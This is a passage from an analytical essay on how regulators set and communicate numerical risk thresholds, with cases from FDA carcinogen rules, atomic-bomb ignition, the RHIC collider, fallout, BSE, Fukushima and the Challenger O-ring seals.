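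The final rule of 1977 raised the figure to 1 in a million. Rodricks credits the proposal to Peter Barton Hutt, FDA's general counsel, and describes it as a policy choice rather than a scientific one. An unsigned set of research notes, *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, quotes the reasons FDA later gave. FDA had decided that 1 in 100 million was "unduly limiting" and did little for public health. It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase cancer risk, so that farmers could use the drugs Congress had allowed. Outside suggestions ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. FDA admitted that choosing between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 was difficult, and said it had taken the more cautious figure.

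The one-in-a-million standard comes only partly from Mantel's remark about the hat, which Kelly called its ultimate origin. Mantel's number was 1 in 100 million, and FDA replaced it with one a hundred times higher. Kelly also wrote that the proposal drew only two comments, although the FDA commissioner had asked for views on the threshold. FDA's 1979 notice, as the research notes quote it, mentions "many comments" that the original level was too strict. If the quotation is accurate, FDA's own account is the better evidence, and there was more debate than Kelly found. But the reasons FDA gave support a range of values, not one in a million in particular.

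The effect of the change depends on how the safe dose is calculated. The table extends Mantel and Bryan's example of 100 mice without tumours to the new risk level and to a linear model, in which risk falls in direct proportion to dose.

| Method | Safe dose at 1 in 100 million | Safe dose at 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan's slope | 1/8,300 of the tested dose | about 1/1,100 |
| Linear model | 1/4,500,000 | 1/45,000 |

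With Mantel and Bryan's slope, accepting a hundred times the risk raises the safe dose only about sevenfold. But the FDA came to prefer the linear model after several publications showed that Mantel and Bryan's method could understate the risk at low doses. In this example, the linear model gives a smaller safe dose at a risk of 1 in a million than the older method gave at 1 in 100 million. Quoting the risk level without the method therefore leaves out much of what determines how strict it is.

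FDA's final version of the rule dates from 1987 and was still in the US government's online code in August 2026 (eCFR, *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals*, 1987). The printed Code of Federal Regulations (2018) sets the maximum lifetime risk of cancer "in the test animals" at one in a million. FDA assumes that a residue at this level does not significantly increase the risk to people who eat the meat.

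FDA could thus permit a small calculated risk under a law that demanded no residue. *Unresolved Issues in the Conflict Between Individual Freedom and Government Control* (Hutt, 1978) said that under the policy of Congress and FDA over the previous 70 years, "no risk can be tolerated" in food. Rodricks remembers Hutt saying that FDA did not permit doses that were only "virtually" safe. Hutt dropped the word "virtually" from Mantel and Bryan's term and called the result a "safe dose".

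### From meat to waste sites

According to Kelly, the FDA regarded a risk of one in a million as "essentially zero", too small to need further attention, and specifically said that this was not a definition of an acceptable level of residues. She compared what happened next to an official deciding that a car moving at less than one mile per hour counts as standing still, and other officials then adopting one mile per hour as the speed limit.

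Other agencies had good reasons to want a number. Rodricks believes that the 1977 rule drew the attention of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had many carcinogens to regulate and no systematic way to regulate them. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene because the regulator had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* describes that ruling as a strong signal that agencies had to quantify a risk before regulating it. An agency that calculates a risk then has to decide whether it is large enough to matter, and FDA had already published a number for making that decision.

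In 1991 Kelly phoned government agencies, environmental groups, law firms and two former heads of the EPA to ask where the one-in-a-million criterion came from. No agency could cite a source. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another had assumed that "one-in-a-million sounded like such a nice phrase". A former FDA lawyer thought people had repeated the figure so often that it gained the standing of firm policy.

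The written rules were looser than the phrase "one in a million" suggested. EPA's 1990 plan for cleaning up hazardous waste sites made one in a million a "point of departure" for discussion and treated risks of up to 1 in 10,000 as generally acceptable. Travis and three co-authors (1987) examined the cancer risks behind federal decisions and found surprising consistency. Kelly summarises their result, from 132 decisions, as a working threshold of about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the figure officials usually quoted.

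Applying the number to waste sites instead of food also changed its effect. If all 220 million Americans of the late 1970s had eaten meat with a lifetime risk of one in a million, the expected toll would have been 220 cancers, or about three a year. At a waste site with 1,000 neighbours, the same individual risk means an expected 0.001 cancers over their lifetimes, or one case for every thousand such sites. Neighbours may reasonably want the same individual protection as people who eat meat, but the cost of providing it is shared among far fewer people. Kelly cites a proposed rule on burning hazardous waste that would have cost $288 million for each cancer it prevented.

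Kelly was a toxicology consultant who wanted regulators to relax cleanup targets, and her telephone survey was informal. Her evidence shows that officials did not know where the number came from, but that doesn't mean the number was too strict, because a limit may be sensible even if its origins are forgotten.

Later uses of the figure have drifted further. *Carcinogenic risk of food additive AF-2 banned in Japan* treats a lifetime risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 as "socially acceptable", although FDA's notices record an agency's choice and include no measurement of what society would accept. A study of bread and flour in Iran, *Human health risk assessment of arsenic and potentially toxic elements exposure*, gives EPA's acceptable range as 1 to 4 in a million and says anything higher requires intervention. The top of that range is 25 times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 in EPA's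 cleanup plan, and may be a copying error.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1942, physicists working on an atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to keep the reaction going, a single bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued against this possibility in a Los Alamos report in 1946, the year after the first bomb test.

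*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) summarises their reasoning. They concluded that a nitrogen reaction was unreasonable to expect to spread, and that one consuming the entire atmosphere was less likely still. They conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed, and recommended further work. They did not estimate the chance of catastrophe, and Kent found nothing in the report from which to calculate it.

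In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the scientific leaders of the bomb project, in the magazine *American Weekly*. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original calculations, where the figure of three in a million came from. Bethe replied through an intermediary that the 1946 analysis was definitive. He said the conditions for a runaway reaction could not plausibly arise, so giving a probability made no sense. He thought Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

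Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, since he apparently never corrected Buck's account, which made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what Compton meant. He may have set a threshold before the test, or he may have chosen the figure many years later to convey to a novelist that the danger was tiny. If he meant it literally, he was willing to accept a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. Kent knew of no controversy after the interview appeared.

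In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a very powerful AI. If Bethe was right, nobody made this kind of calculation for the bomb.

### A bound on the chance of destroying the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to run the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Press reports had suggested it might destroy the planet. Physicists paid most attention to strangelets, hypothetical particles of an unfamiliar kind of matter. A negatively charged strangelet that survived long enough might fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against this convincing, but two groups also looked for evidence in nature.

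Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to derive upper bounds on the chance of a catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, causing collisions that should also have produced dangerous strangelets if they exist. Dar and colleagues did something similar with the observed rate of exploding stars, and their main bound was 1 in 50 million.

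These results give only an upper bound on the risk, which is weaker than an estimate, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent argued that a bound is reassuring on its own only if people would still go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high.

The physicists' descriptions of their bounds did not meet this test. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues gave a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on their most cautious assumptions, and wrote that it left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million ten-year runs. If each run had a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth, the chance that one of them would do so would be about 63%.

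Brookhaven's director and two physicists writing in *Nature* repeated the reassurance, and Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the first paper. After he criticised it, Busza and colleagues removed their comforting descriptions. They also refined the calculation, which lowered the bounds tenfold, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They considered the theoretical arguments sufficient by themselves. In April 2003 Brookhaven was still directing readers of its website to the original version.

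Errors can survive in a critic's work too. Kent stated the most cautious of these bounds at twice its true value in his paper, and corrected it only in 2015, after a reader asked about it.

### Kent's arithmetic

Kent calculated expected deaths by multiplying each bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion. Dar and colleagues' bound of 1 in 50 million gives 120 deaths, and Busza and colleagues' revised cautious bound of 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000. He doubted that any government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Risk analysts usually assume that people are averse to large losses, so he argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people.

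He then compared the collider with an existing British standard:

1. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators of nuclear waste disposal sites to keep working to reduce the risk until it was below 1 in a million a year.
2. That figure applied to the small group of people most at risk, so an accident of this kind would typically kill about five people.
3. The world's population was 6 billion ÷ 5 = 1.2 billion times larger than that group.
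4. If the acceptable chance shrinks in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing everyone is 1 in a million ÷ 1.2 billion, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. That is one in a million billion.

Dar and colleagues' bound, spread evenly over ten years, is 2 in a billion a year, about two million times Kent's limit. Kent added that counting the future generations who would never live could make the limit another ten million times stricter, though he acknowledged this step was controversial.

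### Objections to scaling up a limit

Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. As an objection to calculating expected deaths in general, this is hard to defend, since regulators routinely multiply probabilities by numbers of people. There are better objections to 10⁻¹⁵ in particular.

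Kent's step from five deaths to 6 billion depends on proportional scaling, a rule that no regulator has adopted for catastrophes of this size. Britain's nuclear regulator uses a less than proportional rule, making its draft upper line ten times stricter for an accident that kills 100 people than for the death of one. The American reactor advisers wanted a more than proportional rule, which would have raised the number of deaths to the power of 1.2. The table applies all three rules to Kent's starting point.

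| Scaling rule | Yearly limit for killing 6 billion people |
|---|---|
| Ten times stricter for each hundredfold increase in deaths | 1 in 35 billion |
| Proportional to deaths (Kent) | 1 in 1.2 million billion |
| Proportional to deaths raised to the power of 1.2 | 1 in 79 million billion |

The first and last limits differ by a factor of about two million, and neither the British regulator nor the American advisers were considering the end of the world, so the precise value of 10⁻¹⁵ deserves little confidence. Kent's more modest claim is better supported, because Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in a billion a year exceeds even the loosest of the three limits. The most favourable of Busza and colleagues' revised bounds, about 2 in a trillion a year, would meet the loosest limit but not Kent's.

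The starting point is also open to dispute. HSE warned that the nuclear limits would not apply unchanged to every industry, because hazards differ and people may accept some more readily than others. A waste site and a physics experiment also bring different benefits. Kent accepted that a discovery at RHIC might save many lives, and that this could in principle justify some risk. But he pointed out that nobody had made that case, and that the physicists had argued only that the risk was negligible.

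It may also be impossible to show that any risk is as low as 10⁻¹⁵, because the chance that a team of physicists has made a mistake in its reasoning is much higher than that. Busza and colleagues conceded in their revision that some additional pessimistic assumptions could invalidate their bounds. Kent replied that further theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds substantially, and that some interesting experiments might have to wait.

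Some of those involved at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the collider's risk with that of asteroids. The yearly chance of an asteroid causing human extinction might be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, so they suggested that an artificial risk below 1 in a billion would be acceptable. Dar and colleagues' bound narrowly fails this test too. Kent objected that natural dangers do not entitle anyone to impose avoidable ones. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify this by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

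### Where a shared number helps

Kent wanted people to agree on numerical limits before an experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. He doubted that everyone would agree on one figure and offered his own as a contribution to the debate. Quoting 10⁻¹⁵ as the British limit for global catastrophe would repeat the mistake Kelly described.

FDA's experience shows that a shared figure can be useful even when its exact value is arbitrary. Mantel and Bryan had warned that demanding absolute safety can let large risks through, because officials who cannot get proof of safety settle for an experiment that found no harm. With a target of one in a million, officials must work out how far below the tested dose a safe one lies. The target also allowed FDA to treat potent and weak carcinogens consistently, whatever the laboratory equipment could detect. In 1979 FDA ended the use of DES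 in livestock, partly because the residues in food did not meet the new criteria.

A common figure also means that agencies don't have to argue about each chemical from the beginning. New Jersey's environment department, for example, treated added risks from a new waste incinerator as negligible below 1 in a million and unacceptable above 1 in 10,000. It judged cases in between individually, so it could consider a particular plant's costs and benefits, which a single cut-off would exclude.

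Repetition was most harmful when people could no longer find out what a number had been for. The FDA had published its figure with a method, a purpose and an invitation to comment, so Kelly could use that record to argue that waste sites were a different problem. Compton's figure came with no calculation, so 41 years later Kent had to ask one of the surviving physicists whether it had ever meant anything.

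## How officials describe a remaining risk, and what their words do

Most people never read a regulator's tables. They hear about a risk when a minister or the head of an agency answers a question in public, often before scientists agree on the answer. An uncertain assessment can then become a firm assurance in four steps:

1. Scientists give an official an assessment with a wide margin of uncertainty.
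2. A journalist, a critic or a worried parent asks the official whether the thing is safe.
3. The official leaves out the uncertainty, or compares the risk with a familiar one.
4. The official defends policies that fit the answer, and evidence against it becomes a political problem.

A scientist who calls a risk "probably very small" and a minister who calls it "safe" may believe the same thing, and neither need be lying, but only the scientist has left open the possibility of harm. Starr's caution in 1969 about "the influence of authorities or dogma" on the involuntary risks people accept applies to answers like the minister's.

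### Fallout and the brick house

In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, who ran a hospital in French Equatorial Africa, warned in a statement from Oslo that fallout from nuclear weapons tests might be dangerous. The chemist Willard Libby was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which carried out the American tests. He read the statement in the press and replied "as a scientist" in an open letter dated the next day (Libby 1957), which the commission released to reporters.

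Libby tried to show that the risk from fallout was extremely small compared with risks people accept as a normal part of life, not that fallout was harmless. Strontium-90, a radioactive element that builds up in bone, was giving children's new bone about as much extra radiation as the children would get by moving from a beach to the top of a hill a few hundred feet high, where cosmic rays are slightly stronger. Fallout also exposed the average American to between one and five thousandths of a roentgen a year from outside the body, compared with 150 thousandths from natural sources. In some countries, living in a brick house instead of a wooden one could add 40 thousandths.

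These are good comparisons of dose, because both sides are amounts of radiation over the same period and other scientists could check them. But a small dose to each person can still harm many people. Suppose, for illustration, that natural radiation caused a genetic defect in 1 of every 1,000 children. If harm is proportional to dose, fallout at 1% of the natural level would add 1 in 100,000, or 1,000 children a year if there were 100 million births a year. Libby's statement that the genetic effect must be very small compared with that of natural radiation would still be true.

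He also argued that records showed no obvious excess of leukaemia or bone cancer among people living at high altitude or on uranium-rich ground. He admitted that studies for the United Nations were still under way and that the records were patchy. Such records could easily miss an effect of this size.

Another comparison used the maximum permissible concentration of strontium-90. American children's new bone contained 1/2,000 of the amount permitted for atomic workers. Expert groups recommended a limit ten times stricter for whole populations, so the children were at 0.5% of that limit. Libby expected the level to rise about sixfold, to 3% of the stricter limit, if testing continued at the same rate until 2011. That margin is wide, but its significance depends on what the limit represents. Libby told Schweitzer that the permissible concentrations were not safety limits, but indicated that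 effects would become definitely detectable at considerably higher levels, perhaps ten times higher.

His national averages were of little use for judging the risk to the people who received most of the fallout, such as families living downwind of a test site. He was writing about worldwide fallout and named two hazards, strontium-90 and radiation reaching the reproductive organs. He did not discuss radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland, can cause cancer there, and matters most in the first weeks after a test.

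Libby ended by moving from the size of the risk to whether people should accept it. "We accept risk as payment for our pleasures, our comforts, and our material progress," he wrote. A family in a brick house has the use of the house, but Schweitzer's patients in Gabon received fallout from tests in which they had no say. Libby answered that giving up the tests would expose free people everywhere to a much greater danger. He may have been right, but that was a political judgement, and his figures for hills and houses were no evidence for it.

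In *Remarks Prepared by Dr. Willard F. Libby*, from the same month, Libby suggested that public concern might come from a general fear of the unknown, and that wider knowledge of the doses would do much to calm it. But specialists who knew the doses also disagreed with one another. That September, a committee of the Federation of American Scientists noted in *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957) that some disagreement remained even among scientists, after several detailed reports and two weeks of open congressional hearings.

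### British beef

Unlike Libby, British ministers had almost no measurements of the human risk from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that appeared in the 1980s. Lord Phillips, who led the public inquiry, described the problem as "a known hazard to cattle and an unknown hazard to humans" (Farrar and Davis, 2000, *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*).

According to a minister's account of the inquiry's findings in Hansard (2001), ministers knew by 24 February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about a possible link between BSE and human health, and did not tell the public. On 6 May 1990 scientists learned that a cat had died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE might pass between species. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, wrongly assumed that the cat's death had nothing to do with BSE. Ten days later he tried to get his four-year-old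 daughter Cordelia to eat a beefburger in front of the cameras. The microbiologist Hugh Pennington recalled in the London Review of Books that the burger was too hot and she refused it.

The burger Gummer offered his child could not have shown whether beef was safe, because the human disease takes years to appear. Clare Tomkins, who fell ill with it in October 1996, was a vegetarian and had presumably caught it before she gave up meat. But Gummer had few good options. The Telegraph reported the inquiry's understanding that a newspaper had challenged him to show his confidence in this way. If he had refused, people would have concluded that the minister would not feed British beef to his own child. The inquiry thought that, with hindsight, he might have chosen the wrong option, but said he should not be criticised for it.

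Ministers kept reassuring people for years. Stephen Dorrell, a later health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef, but in March 1996 he had to announce that BSE had probably spread to humans. By the time Phillips reported in October 2000, the human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, had killed 80 people, according to The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances*.

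Phillips found that the government had not lied. It believed the risk to humans was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* summarised the criticism that ministers had repeatedly told people beef was safe without explaining that BSE might be able to infect them. Phillips called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. Dorrell agreed that his own statement had been a mistake, BBC News reported in *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000).

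On the figures available in 2000, "remote" was a defensible word. Eighty deaths over about five years in a country of 58 million people is a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 3.6 million, which is below HSE's limit for a "broadly acceptable" risk. But nobody could have known that in 1990, and because the disease develops slowly, there might still have been many more victims to come. Ministers may have been about right on the size of the risk, but they had no basis for describing it with such certainty.

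The effect of the reassurance on policy is harder to establish. The inquiry criticised Kenneth Clarke, health secretary from 1988 to 1990, for failing to ensure a proper review of the implications of an early scientific report on BSE. It also found serious failures in enforcing the safety measures, and said that a political desire for deregulation had made these failures worse. A government that has called beef safe has less reason to enforce the rules strictly in slaughterhouses, but the lax enforcement had other causes too.

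### Twenty millisieverts for schoolchildren

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the Japanese government had to decide which schools could let their pupils play outside. It could draw on advice from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which is summarised in a report by the government's investigation committee. In normal times, the ICRP recommends a limit of 1 millisievert (mSv) a year for the public. During an emergency, it advises authorities to choose a reference level between 20 and 100 mSv a year. For people living with contamination afterwards, it advises them to choose a level between 1 and 20 mSv a year and keep reducing doses below it.

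On 19 April the education ministry (MEXT) announced a level of 20 mSv a year for schools, the top of the range for life after an accident. It converted this into a schoolyard reading of 3.8 microsieverts an hour, at or above which schools should restrict outdoor activities. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Fukushima and Hiroshima* described the figure as the acceptable limit for outdoor activities, and many parents must have understood it that way.

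Toshiso Kosako, a professor of radiation safety at the University of Tokyo and special adviser to the cabinet, resigned ten days later. *20 Millisieverts for Children and Kosako Toshiso's Resignation* (2012) translates his statement. He wrote that 20 mSv was suitable for an emergency lasting days, or a week or two at most, and that schools teaching a normal timetable should keep to 1 mSv, or 5 in exceptional cases. Even among Japan's 84,000 radiation workers, very few received 20 mSv in a year. He had previously sided with the government, testifying against atomic bomb survivors who wanted it to recognise more of their illnesses.

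The ICRP's ranges support only part of what he said. They permit a level of up to 20 mSv a year for people living in a contaminated area, and do not limit this to a week or two. But the government had to choose a figure within the range, and it chose the highest for children. The ICRP assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, although researchers had not established a clear relationship below 100 mSv. On that assumption, a child who received 20 mSv would run twenty times the added risk of one who received 1 mSv.

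Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, answered Kosako the next day. In *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2011), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, he attributed the objection to a "misconception or misunderstanding". He said the guideline did not mean that children could receive 20 mSv, because the calculation behind it was deliberately pessimistic. It assumed that a child spent 8 hours in the middle of the schoolyard and 16 hours in a wooden building every day of the year. In practice, the level inside schools was about a tenth of the level outside, and 11 of the 13 schools with restrictions had already fallen below 3.8.

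His arithmetic can be reconstructed:

- schoolyard: 8 hours × 3.8 = 30.4 microsieverts a day
- wooden building: 16 hours × about 1.5 = 24.3 microsieverts a day, which implies that the walls cut the level to 40%
- total: 54.7 microsieverts a day × 365 days = 20 mSv a year

On the same assumptions, a child who stays inside the school building for all 8 hours still receives about 10 mSv a year, almost 9 of it during the other 16 hours, in the wooden building. Edano was right that actual doses would be lower, especially as radiation levels fell. But most of the precautions he listed applied to the school day, so they could cut the calculated dose by only about half for a child whose home was as contaminated as the schoolyard.

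Parents were not persuaded. Yamamoto (2011) reported in *Fukushima and Hiroshima* that on 2 May about 350 residents of Fukushima went to a parliamentary building in Tokyo and put soil from a schoolyard in front of officials. On 23 May, 70 parents and 650 supporters gathered at the ministry. According to *MEXT Building Circled by a Human Chain*, by the campaign group FoE Japan, officials told them that the ministry did not consider 20 mSv a safety standard and aimed to bring exposure down to 1 mSv, and the parents asked for that in writing.

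On 27 May, MEXT (2011) said it would aim to reduce the dose that pupils received in school to 1 mSv or less that fiscal year, and would help pay to treat the soil of any schoolyard that measured 1 microsievert an hour or more. It kept the range of 1 to 20 mSv as a guide. The Japan Times (2011) called the new target nonbinding and the earlier rule binding. Another news report, *Fukushima schoolchildren long to play outdoors again*, said simply that the ministry had lowered the standard to 1 mSv.

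The 20 mSv figure covered the whole day and the 1 mSv target only the hours at school, so the change was not a twentyfold cut. A child who spent 200 school days entirely indoors, at a school whose yard measured 3.8 microsieverts per hour, would receive about 0.6 mSv there. The school could therefore meet the new target without treating its soil. The money for soil treatment probably protected children more than the new target did, since it let schools reduce the radiation instead of keeping pupils inside.

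The government changed other limits because it could not work within the old ones. On 14 March, after the plant's owner raised concerns that work might have to stop, officials increased the emergency limit for workers from 100 to 250 mSv. Fukushima Prefecture began washing people's whole bodies only at a radiation reading almost eight times higher than before, partly because water was short and the nights were freezing. These decisions may have been sensible, but they reflected what the authorities could manage, and the public can easily mistake such changes for new evidence about safety.

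### Measuring what a leader's words do

None of these cases shows how far official words changed what people did. British shoppers may have kept buying beef because they believed Gummer or because they liked beef. For better causal evidence, researchers need a sudden statement by a leader and daily records of behaviour for people inside and outside that leader's audience.

Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2023), in *More than Words*, found all of these in Brazil. In March 2020 President Jair Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the danger of COVID-19 and challenged scientific advice to stay apart. The researchers used location data from about 60 million mobile devices to calculate the share of phones that stayed within 450 metres of home each day from 4 February to 7 April, according to the University of Cambridge. They compared this with how each of Brazil's 5,570 municipalities had voted in the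 first round of the 2018 presidential election.

Ajzenman and his co-authors used a statistical model that accounts for anything that affected the whole country on a given day, such as a public holiday, and for lasting differences between places, such as a farming town where people always travel far. They could then test whether travel patterns in places that supported Bolsonaro diverged from those elsewhere after he spoke. In an invented example, if the share of phones near home fell from 50% to 46% in places that supported him and from 50% to 49% elsewhere, they would attribute the extra fall of 3 percentage points to his remarks.

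Social distancing fell immediately in the municipalities that supported him, relative to the others, and the drop lasted at least a week. Credit card spending rose at the same time, so a fault in the phone data is an unlikely explanation. The effect came mainly from places with more local media, active Twitter accounts and a larger share of evangelical Christians, an important group among his voters, as one would expect if people were responding to the message itself.

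However, Bolsonaro's words only partly offset a large increase in caution. Even in the 3% of cities where he was most popular, the share of phones staying near home had risen by an average of 24 percentage points since the outbreak began.

The comparison also cannot show how much his remarks changed behaviour in Brazil as a whole. If his opponents stayed at home more because they distrusted him, the gap would widen even if his supporters took no more risk. The voting data are for whole municipalities, so they don't show how the people whose phones were tracked voted. The remarks were also not quite offhand, since Cavalcanti, Ajzenman and Da Mata wrote in the working-paper version that he had dismissed the risks "publicly and emphatically" and advised against isolation.

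The study concerns a disease, and its result may not carry over to nuclear power or AI. Brazilians who trusted the president's reassurance could go out the same afternoon. People who live near a reactor have no such daily choice, so official reassurance would have to affect their votes, protests and decisions about where to live, which change slowly and for many reasons. The study makes it plausible that the head of a government or an AI company can make listeners less careful, particularly those who already support the speaker, but it gives no basis for estimating the size of the effect.

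### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

When a reassurance turns out to be wrong, people reconsider whether to trust the official who gave it. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 survey of acceptable risk, has argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. An accident or a broken assurance is a definite event that makes the news, whereas the evidence for trusting somebody is mostly days when nothing happens.

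Even a rational listener would behave this way. Suppose that a reliable official's reassurances prove false 1 time in 100 and a careless official's 1 time in 5, and that a listener is 90% sure an official is reliable. After one false reassurance, the listener should be only about 31% sure. Each reassurance that proves true restores a little confidence, because careless officials are usually right too, and it takes about fourteen true reassurances to get back to 90%. The figures are invented, but confidence falls faster than it recovers whenever a false reassurance is much rarer from a reliable official than from a careless one.

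A single human case refutes an official's claim that there is "no conceivable risk". An official who had instead said "we think the risk is remote, but we cannot yet rule it out" would lose less trust, because that statement would still be consistent with the case. Phillips similarly said that politicians should make it plain to the public that they are not certain.

The damage also spreads to other subjects. The public felt betrayed when the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably infected people. *Whitehall condemned over BSE* quotes the inquiry's report, which called confidence in official statements about risk "a further casualty of BSE". In *Japan’s government faces looming crisis over ‘whack-a-mole’ nuclear policies*, one father in Fukushima, called Sasaki, described how assurances passed from the safety commission through the government and the prefecture to the school principals,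 who told parents that it was safe. "That's when I knew it was time to get my kids out of school," he said.

Edano's response to Kosako probably made such distrust worse. When a reporter asked about the prime minister's responsibility for appointing Kosako, Edano said he understood that Kosako specialised mainly in nuclear reactors. But Kosako said in his statement that he had focused mainly on radiation protection as an adviser. Someone watching had to conclude that the government either had appointed an adviser who lacked the relevant expertise or was disregarding one who had it.

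### The case for reassurance

Officials often have good reason to try to calm people, because alarm also does harm, as American cranberry growers found in 1959. In Fukushima, schools kept children indoors and out of swimming pools as the weather grew warmer. One pupil in *Fukushima schoolchildren long to play outdoors again* complained of having nothing to sketch but the corridor and lockers. Children who can't run about for months are certain to lose something, while the risk they avoid may be very small. A minister who never mentions that loss also misleads people.

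According to a review of the Fukushima response published by the International House of Japan (2026), most people could not interpret radiation doses and needed a yardstick. MEXT (2011) supplied one by publishing its school readings with a chart of familiar exposures, including a return flight between Tokyo and New York, a chest X-ray, a CT scan and the natural background. Someone who has never heard of a microsievert learns more from a comparison with a flight than from the number alone.

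Fear of panic is a weaker reason when officials use it to withhold information. Japan's SPEEDI computer system predicted where the wind would carry radioactive material. The investigation committee's later report found that by mid-April officials had almost agreed to withhold some of SPEEDI's results for fear of confusing people. Edano overruled them on 25 April and ordered everything released. Some residents who fled on the evening of 15 March had probably already gone in the same direction as the radioactive material. The forecasts didn't include how much the plant was releasing, so nobody can be sure that publishing them earlier would have sent these residents another way. But the forecasts did predict the material's direction, which people needed to know when choosing a road.

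The committee's interim report said that someone at a ministry meeting in March had warned of "unnecessary confusion" if the predictions were made public. The committee withdrew the passage after other participants denied this.

### When a comparison is fair

Comparing a new risk with a familiar one can inform people or mislead them. The table lists four conditions for a fair comparison, with examples from fallout, beef and Fukushima.

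| Condition | A comparison that meets it | A comparison that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures cover the same kind of exposure | Yearly dose from fallout and from the walls of a house | Japan's 20 mSv for the whole day and 1 mSv for school hours |
| Both risks are known about equally well, or the speaker says which is not | Doses from fallout and from cosmic rays | Beef in 1990 and a food with a long safety record |
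| The figure applies to the people who are asking | Radiation readings from their children's own school | A national average, for people living downwind of a test |
| The comparison describes how large the risk is, not whether to accept it | Fallout and living on a hill | A CT scan, as a reason for pupils to accept the same dose |

Speakers break the last condition most often, and this breach is also the hardest to notice. A patient has a CT scan because a doctor expects it to help, and the patient can refuse. The same dose from a contaminated playground helps nobody and is difficult to avoid. Comparing the playground to a scan gives parents a rough idea of the dose, but they still need to know why their children should receive it and what it would cost to prevent.

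The second condition would have ruled out most of what British ministers said about beef. Compton's figure of three in a million also fails it, because listeners could not tell whether anyone had calculated it. Official remarks on AI have the same problem when they compare a risk nobody has measured with one backed by decades of statistics.

A fair answer need not be long or frightening. Edano could have told parents that, on cautious assumptions, a child at a school right at the limit would receive 20 mSv in a year, twenty times the normal limit for the public, and that almost half of it would come from time spent away from school. He could have added that radiation levels were falling and that scientists disagreed about the harm from doses this low, and explained the drawbacks of choosing 5 or 10 mSv instead. Parents might still have rejected the limit, but they could then have argued about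 whether avoiding those drawbacks was worth the extra dose to their children.

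## How organisations come to treat warning signs as normal

The ministers who told the British public that beef was safe mostly believed it. Engineers and managers can likewise convince themselves that a faulty machine is safe by accepting one small fault after another. Diane Vaughan based her idea of the normalisation of deviance on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven astronauts on 28 January 1986. Investigators published detailed records of the shuttle programme, so readers can follow the decisions flight by flight and check her account against them. AI companies had a series of warning signs in 2026 and have published enough about them for a first comparison with the shuttle.

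### Flying with damaged seals

Two solid-fuel rocket boosters helped launch the space shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary as backup. If hot gas burned through a joint, the shuttle and its crew would probably be lost. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch the rings.

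A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. In a 1979 memo, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint opened. NASA required a working backup for such parts, so its officials signed a waiver of that requirement in March 1983. Several of them still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

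The table shows the main damage to the rings and why the shuttle kept flying.

| Launch | Damage found afterwards | Grounds for flying again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring eroded by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
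| January 1985 | Hot gas got past primary rings and heated a secondary ring, on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
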